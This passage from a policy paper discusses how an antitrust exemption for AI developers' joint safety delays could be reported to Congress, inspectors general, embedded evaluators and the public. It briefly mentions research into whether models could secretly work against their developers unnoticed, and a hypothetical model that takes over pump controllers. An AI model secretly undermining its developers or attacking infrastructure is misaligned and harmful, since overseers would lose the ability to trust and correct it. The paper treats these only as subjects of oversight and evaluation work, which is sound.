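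Urgent notices go to fewer people but arrive sooner. The President must normally tell the two intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit the notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. An AI law could similarly require the Justice Department to forward each notice within two days to the senior Democrat and senior Republican on a few named committees. Those members would still have most of the 120 days to ask questions.

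### The law on international agreements

The closest model for reports on safety agreements is the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress passed after senators discovered that presidents had made secret military commitments abroad. The State Department had to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. If the President thought publication would harm national security, the text went only to the foreign affairs committees, which had to keep it secret until the President released it. A separate law provided for publishing the other agreements.

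Officials often reported late. Congress responded by forbidding the government to spend money on carrying out agreements it had reported late (Congressional Research Service, 2023). These bans applied in 1988 and 1989 and again from 2005 to 2007, then expired. Officials could also omit some arrangements because the reporting rules excluded minor undertakings and those that lacked "precision and specificity".

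Congress reformed the act in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, and the changes took effect 270 days later, according to the U.S. Code. The State Department must now report to Congress every month, explain the legal authority for each agreement, and include some important arrangements that are not legally binding. It must publish most agreements on its website within 120 days after they take effect. Classified agreements still go to Congress but are not published.

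Under the original rule, Congress might not have learned until 30 April of a delay that began on 1 March. Under the monthly rule, it would know sometime in April. The public might not see the agreement until 29 June, the day after the delay ended. That would be too late for a customer to challenge the agreement while the delay was in effect, but early enough to sue for damages.

The State Department had little to lose by reporting late, at least in the years without a spending ban. If the law made the exemption conditional on A, B and C sending their notice directly to the committees, they would probably send it on time to avoid losing the exemption. They also would not lose it because an official forgot to forward the notice. They would still have a reason to write the notice vaguely, as diplomats do, so the law would also need to specify its contents.

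### What members could do with a notice

A member of Congress may know about an agreement and still be unable to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance program that he was not allowed to discuss with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. A senator who received A, B and C's test results without an engineer to explain them would have the same problem.

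Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. GAO, its auditing agency, now has a science and technology team that could help. But the law would have to let that team read the notices, and few people on the team are likely to know both AI models and pump controllers.

A committee also depends on others for its facts. If the developers send the Justice Department only a one-page letter, the committee gets only that letter. It could subpoena the rest from the companies, but that may take longer than the delay. A committee without an enforceable right to the evidence may get nothing. For example, White (2026), writing for Anthropic, refused to give the British committee METR's full report.

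Members of Congress who thought the delay was a cartel could not cancel it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to overrule an executive action only by passing a law, which the President can veto. For some international agreements, Congress uses "report-and-wait" laws, under which the agreement can't take effect until Congress has had time to examine it. Such a wait would be dangerous here if the three models were ready for release. Members could still question officials, press the department to sue, and narrow the exemption before the next agreement.

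Leaks become more likely as more people read a notice. If each reader independently has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with 20 readers and about 66% with all 535 members of Congress. The threat of punishment may not deter members, because the Constitution protects what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put most of it in the public record. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for doing so.

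Members may also use notices against their political opponents. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts hearings and subpoenas about AI, including questions about companies' financial ties to the Trump administration. A committee would have good reason to ask whether the department had approved of a delay because the developers were donors. But it could also release an embarrassing passage and withhold one that explained it. Sending each notice to senior members of both parties would at least give the other party the information it needed to object.

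### Inspectors general and expert panels

An inspector general works inside a federal agency, investigates it, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Since 2016, inspectors general have had a right to all their agency's records unless a statute expressly mentions them and limits their access. Section 3(e) doesn't mention inspectors general, so the Justice Department's could probably read every notice, even though the clause seems to shut out almost everybody else.

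The inspector general could find out whether anyone in the Antitrust Division had read A, B and C's letter, and whether the division had treated a similar agreement by D more harshly. Inspectors general have done comparable work on other secret filings. When the FBI wants to wiretap a suspected foreign agent, it applies to a court that hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. A later review of 29 other applications found 209 errors, though the department considered only four of them material.

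The judges who approved the Page applications missed those errors because they relied on what the FBI told them. This is a good argument for letting someone compare safety filings with the underlying evidence. But the inspector general's report came out three years after the first Page application. Inspectors general also have less job security than they appear to. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

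A panel of experts with security clearances could judge the danger itself. The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the secret program under which the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records. It reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The public could read this conclusion without seeing the case files, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

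A similar panel for safety agreements would need people who understand AI models, industrial equipment and competition. It would also need protection from the officials it might criticize. The privacy board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently let some outside experts see information that the public can't. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions, and it required heavy redactions in METR's November assessment. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend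 on it financially or operationally.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, which METR itself had disclosed, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it gives them. A bank can't remove its supervisors. This difference matters most for an antitrust law, which could make the evaluators' continued access a condition of the exemption.

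OpenAI chose four organizations in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks and terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months. They are studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
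- Transluce is spending six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire analyzes the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves each Transluce employee and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A similar rule would be useful in an antitrust exemption, with the complete findings going to the antitrust agency instead of a board committee.

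Apollo Research has a different restriction. It can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency". The restriction prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it could also keep it from publishing a true warning from an employee who has no documents.

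In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety program falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's work looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

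| Reviewer | Who chooses them | What they see | What they may publish | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The President, with the Senate's consent | Almost all of the agency's records | Findings about the agency | Officials, to protect legally secret information |
| Privacy board | The President, with the Senate's consent | Classified counterterrorism records | Unclassified findings and advice | Officials, to protect classified information |
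| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Much of what an employee sees | Its findings, without a veto | Anthropic, to protect non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, including what it could not assess | OpenAI can ask for cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves each person | A few models, selected tests and past results | Findings about released models | OpenAI can ask for cuts to non-public information |

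Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses. An evaluator holding test evidence from A, B and C would be an even more attractive target, so it should read the most dangerous files at the developers' offices and not take copies away.

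### Whether a reviewer could certify the agreement

Customers would find it useful if a reviewer could certify that A, B and C's agreement matches the danger they describe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a workable method, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For example, a reviewer could easily check the claim that a model took control of a pump controller in 31 of 50 attempts by repeating the test. If the model succeeded only once, the claim would almost certainly be wrong. The reviewer should choose the copy of the model to test, because a developer that wanted to exaggerate the danger could supply a copy that had extra training in hacking.

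The reviewer could also test whether the version on sale lacks the dangerous capability, and whether the developers have removed anything else. The reviewer would need access to all three companies and would have to avoid passing secrets between them. METR has worked with several competitors at once. All four companies in its report on early 2026 gave it access to their most capable internal models.

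The length of the delay is harder to certify. An AI evaluator may know how well a model attacks a controller, but not how soon utilities can shut down their pumps to install a patch. The evaluator would need help from the equipment makers, and some of them might want a longer delay than they need.

Some dangers are also much harder to measure than hacking. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to test whether a model might try to undermine its developers, and companies don't usually state their safety claims clearly enough for anyone to confirm or refute them. Even full access to the evidence may not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. If an agreement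 concerned loss of control, a reviewer could honestly certify that the developers had run the tests they described, but perhaps not that the tests justified the delay.

Under the Collaboration Act, safety would have to be the developers' exclusive purpose, and the evidence of their purpose is in sales forecasts and executives' emails. Transluce has access to models, tests and safety documents, from which it would learn little about prices. An AI evaluator should therefore certify only that the danger exists and that the restraint fits it, and leave the question of purpose to antitrust lawyers who can demand the emails. Otherwise, A, B and C could give a judge a certificate of good motives from engineers who hadn't seen the sales forecasts.

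## Splitting one filing among several readers

Congress could have A, B and C divide their filing among several readers, because not every reader needs all of it. An engineer who can repeat A's tests on a pump controller doesn't need A's sales forecasts, and a customer waiting for the withheld capability doesn't need the test log. The table shows one way to divide the filing. In the table, "Congress" means the senior Democrat and senior Republican on a few named committees. For industrial equipment, the technical agency would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Readers get their part on the day of filing unless the table gives a later time.

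| Field | Public | Antitrust agency | Technical agency | Congress | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | All | All | All | All | Nobody can question an agreement without knowing who made it |
| Start and end dates | Months only | Exact dates | Exact dates | Exact dates | Customers can notice a delay that runs too long |
| Restraint | All | All | All | All | Customers and D can compare it with the danger |
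| Products affected | Announced products; others at launch | All | All | All | Unannounced names would reveal launch plans to competitors |
| Risk category | One item from a fixed list | Full description | Full description | Full description | Without it, nobody outside can tell whether the restraint fits |
| Test evidence | Short summary; the rest after repairs | Results without attack methods | All | Summary; results on request | Few readers can judge the methods, and every copy can leak |
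| Safeguards | One sentence; details once they are out of use | Short description | All | Short description | Attackers could use the details to avoid detection |
| Verification method | Auditor's name and number of inspections; findings after the delay | All | All | All | Early findings might describe a gap that a developer has yet to close |
| Conditions for ending | General condition; list of weaknesses after repairs | General condition | All | General condition | Until the repairs, the list shows attackers where to strike |
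| Effect on customers | Who must wait and what they lose | All, including each developer's forecasts | None | Public part; forecasts on request | Forecasts can reveal the motive, but competitors should not see them |

The antitrust agency would not hold the attack methods, because its lawyers couldn't judge them and its computers would be one more place to steal them from. It could ask for the methods if it went to court. Each developer would send its forecasts separately, so that developers don't learn one another's price plans while helping to write a safety filing.

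### The risk category and the end date

The risk category is hard to place because customers and attackers would both look for it first. By the earlier test for a single item, publishing "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" adds very little danger. Hiding it would also achieve little, because anyone who reads the restraint, for example that three developers are withholding the ability to attack industrial equipment, can guess the category. To keep the category secret, the agency would have to hide the restraint as well, and customers would then have nothing to compare.

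A fixed list of categories would let developers describe the worst dangers more vaguely. In the U.S. Senate text of the Collaboration Act, for example, one of the six listed risks covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons together. Developers whose models could help someone make a virus more contagious might cite that item and describe the restraint as withholding "some technical abilities". Officials would have to check that the restraint fits the danger, since outsiders couldn't. But the vague label hides the virus only if developers with an ordinary hacking problem use it too, because otherwise readers will infer something worse. A, B and C should use the separate item for critical infrastructure, which would give their customers more information.

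The end date is useful to customers, attackers and D. Publishing only the month makes it slightly less useful to attackers and barely affects customers, since a security firm that reads "June 2027" can complain on 1 July.

The case for publishing the date anyway is that outsiders can check it without help. The security firm can't repeat the tests or inspect the safeguards, but it can try to buy the product in July. If only officials knew the date, A, B and C could extend the delay to September and tell customers that this had always been the plan.

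Some agreements will end when a problem is solved, not on a set date. Felstead cites Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Developers with an agreement without a set end date would still have to publish a month by which they will either resume sales or file again.

### Rules for the register and for secrecy

The split would need a public register with an entry for every agreement. A, B and C's entry would contain everything in the table's public column. A few agreements, such as one against distillation, might need more secrecy at first. Their entries could read "Agreement 4, filed 1 March 2027, details due 1 June 2027". Outsiders would know that an agreement existed, a committee would know which one to ask about, and everybody could see if the details were late. Developers without a register number could not claim the exemption.

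Secrecy should also expire automatically. The agency could publish the remaining parts of a filing six months after the delay ends or a year after filing, whichever comes first. For A, B and C, the date would be 28 December 2027, when other developers will probably have similar models. To keep a passage secret for another six months, a developer would have to identify it and explain who could still misuse it.

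The Justice Department has a similar rule for business reviews, in which companies describe a plan and the department tells them whether it currently intends to sue. The department makes the request public when it answers. Companies that want to delay publication of some passages have to identify them, state the shortest delay they need and show good cause. Harm to their relations with customers or competitors can count as good cause, which is too generous for an agreement to withhold a product.

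Passages that describe attack methods should stay secret by default until the technical agency confirms the repairs. If they were published automatically, an official who forgot a deadline could expose a waterworks to attack. The register would show that a decision was overdue, so a forgotten deadline would embarrass the agency but do no other damage.

The technical agency would also check developers' claims that a passage is dangerous. It might have ten working days to decide, and the passage would stay secret until then. If the agency rejected a claim, the developer could give further reasons before publication.

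Developers would claim too much secrecy if they risked only a rejected claim. One remedy is to take away their antitrust exemption, but if this rule were too harsh, a cautious lawyer who feared treble damages might leave a dangerous passage unmarked. The penalty should therefore apply only to developers who lie about a danger or make claims that no reasonable engineer could believe. For honest mistakes, publishing the passage is enough.

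Losing the exemption in the middle of a delay creates another problem. Suppose the agency discovers in May that A invented a hazard to hide when it found the fault. If the whole agreement lost its protection at once, B and C would have to start selling the dangerous capability or risk a lawsuit. It would be better to make only A liable for damages and let the delay continue until June if the capability really is dangerous.

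The developers should be able to change the terms quickly in an emergency. If the auditor found in April that the models could also attack hospital equipment, the developers could widen the restraint by sending a short message. The change would take effect on receipt and lapse after two weeks unless they sent a full amendment. The register would show the new terms and the date of the change, so the developers couldn't extend the delay every two weeks unnoticed. They could shorten the delay at any time.

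The Collaboration Act contains none of these rules.

### What reformers have proposed

Most proposals focus on which agreements the law should protect and pay little attention to who would read about them. Felstead's 2025 paper comes closest to a split filing. It suggests amending the NCRPA to allow output restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, if the developers agree on them through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". The paper limits these restrictions to narrow triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, but doesn't specify what the developers would publish or who would review it. If Congress changed nothing else in the NCRPA, the public would get only the usual short notice.

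The same paper quotes the Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, dated 30 May 2025. Its exemption covers providing or exchanging "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" in order to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. The Collaboration Act uses much the same words for information sharing. The draft's exemption clause doesn't mention agreements to delay a model. It also doesn't require filings, so the public would have nothing to read. The institute would let the Justice Department and the FTC seek injunctions against anticompetitive conduct, but without filings they would first have to find out about it. Felstead thinks the proposal has "considerable merit" for encouraging information sharing, where speed matters more than a public record.

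The Justice Department and the FTC are also considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their previous guidelines in December 2024, opened an inquiry on 23 February 2026 about replacing them, and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Companies can learn from guidance when the agencies are unlikely to sue, but customers can still sue them.

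Several commenters want safe harbors, meaning categories of conduct that the antitrust agencies would ordinarily leave alone. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asks for one on AI safety and another on AI security. It wants the antitrust agencies to consult technical agencies when designing the safe harbors, but doesn't propose that anyone check individual agreements. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, proposes safe harbors for research, safety testing and some information sharing in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. The proposal excludes naked agreements on output, so A, B and C's delay probably wouldn't qualify, though their shared detection methods might. Neither comment would make companies file or publish anything new.

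The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposes restoring the old safe harbor for companies with a combined market share of up to 20% and adding one for sharing threat intelligence. Three leading AI developers would probably have too large a combined share to qualify for the first. Felstead also doubts that the old market-share safe harbor would help frontier developers.

Other commenters oppose safe harbors altogether. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) wants companies to prove that their justifications are genuine, and would count only benefits in the market where competition suffers. On that view, A, B and C could not rely on the safety of a waterworks that doesn't buy their models. Eleven states and the District of Columbia also oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for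 Competitor Collaborations* (2026). They don't want the agencies to treat an exchange of information as safe merely because it passes through an intermediary, so hiring an outside auditor would not satisfy them.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One existing route is a business review, which several experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce prefer to an exemption. The Justice Department can answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a statement that it doesn't intend to sue describes only its present intention. Through a business review, A, B and C would get a public record, with publication of some passages delayed, but no protection from lawsuits by their customers.

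Hanley and Rao, who reject an exemption, propose a way to structure AI safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Talks can leave a useful public record if officials announce each meeting, list who attended and later release a transcript, much as the Defense Production Act requires. D could learn from such a record that it had been left out. But the record would be a poor substitute for a filing, because developers without an exemption would have good reason to avoid stating any terms in a transcribed meeting.

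Under other schemes, developers report to the government on dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a coordinator that would receive such reports and pass the important ones to agencies and companies that could prepare defenses. These schemes are meant to warn defenders, not to show customers what competitors have agreed, but a coordinator could also do some of the work listed for the technical agency in the table. If A had reported in February that its model took over a controller in 3 of 50 attempts, and the joint filing in March listed 31, the coordinator could ask why the figures differed.

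### Objections to a split filing

Other developers might infer that somebody has made a breakthrough even from an entry with only a number and a date. The inference is stronger when there are fewer agreements. If developers file 20 a year and two of them follow a breakthrough, an unexplained entry has a 10% chance of following one, but if they file only two a year, readers will investigate every entry. While filings are rare, the agency could add new entries only once a month and tell Congress about each filing immediately. Some signal would remain, but that seems worth accepting because the restraint will often become visible anyway when customers can't buy the product.

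Companies might also avoid filing and coordinate informally. Huamani reported a lawsuit in which chatbot subscribers say that four developers have already done so. If an agreement would cost customers $100 million, and there were a 5% chance that a court would find out and award treble damages, the expected cost of not filing would be $15 million. Developers would rather take that risk than publish secrets worth $50 million to them, which is a reason to keep real business secrets out of the public part of a filing.

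In informal coordination, one developer can't be sure that another is waiting unless somebody checks, and Felstead points out that commitments and verification are also evidence of an agreement. Developers who need a reliable delay therefore have more reason to file than those who are satisfied with an informal understanding. They would have less reason to file if the law were vague. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software service RubyGems, and suggests that legal uncertainty about which incidents the reporting duty covers may be partly why. Unlike reporting an incident, filing for an exemption brings developers a benefit, but they still have to know which agreements qualify.

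The agencies may lack the staff to do any of this well. One of the Chamber's experts thinks that weighing competition against safety is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies", and another doubts that today's agencies would perform well. Splitting the filing would require somewhat less of them, since antitrust lawyers would examine the restraint and the forecasts, while engineers would decide whether publishing a passage would help an attacker. But engineers may be scarce too, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Companies that file large mergers pay fees, some over $2 million, and AI developers could pay for the reviewers in the same way. The money should go through the Treasury, so that the reviewers' jobs don't depend on pleasing A.

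A partial record can also mislead customers, who may see an official number and assume that the government has approved the agreement. Every entry should state how far officials have got in their review, such as "not yet reviewed", "secrecy claims checked" or "tests repeated". If an entry still read "not yet reviewed" in May, customers would know not to rely on it, and Congress would know that the agency was behind.

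Labels can't fully solve the problem. "Tests repeated" means that the danger is real, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that 120 days is reasonable. A partial record is most misleading when nobody reads the unpublished part, so the agency should also publish how many filings it has examined in full and how many secrecy claims it has rejected. If it accepted every claim for three years, either the developers were unusually restrained in what they claimed or the engineers didn't check the claims carefully.
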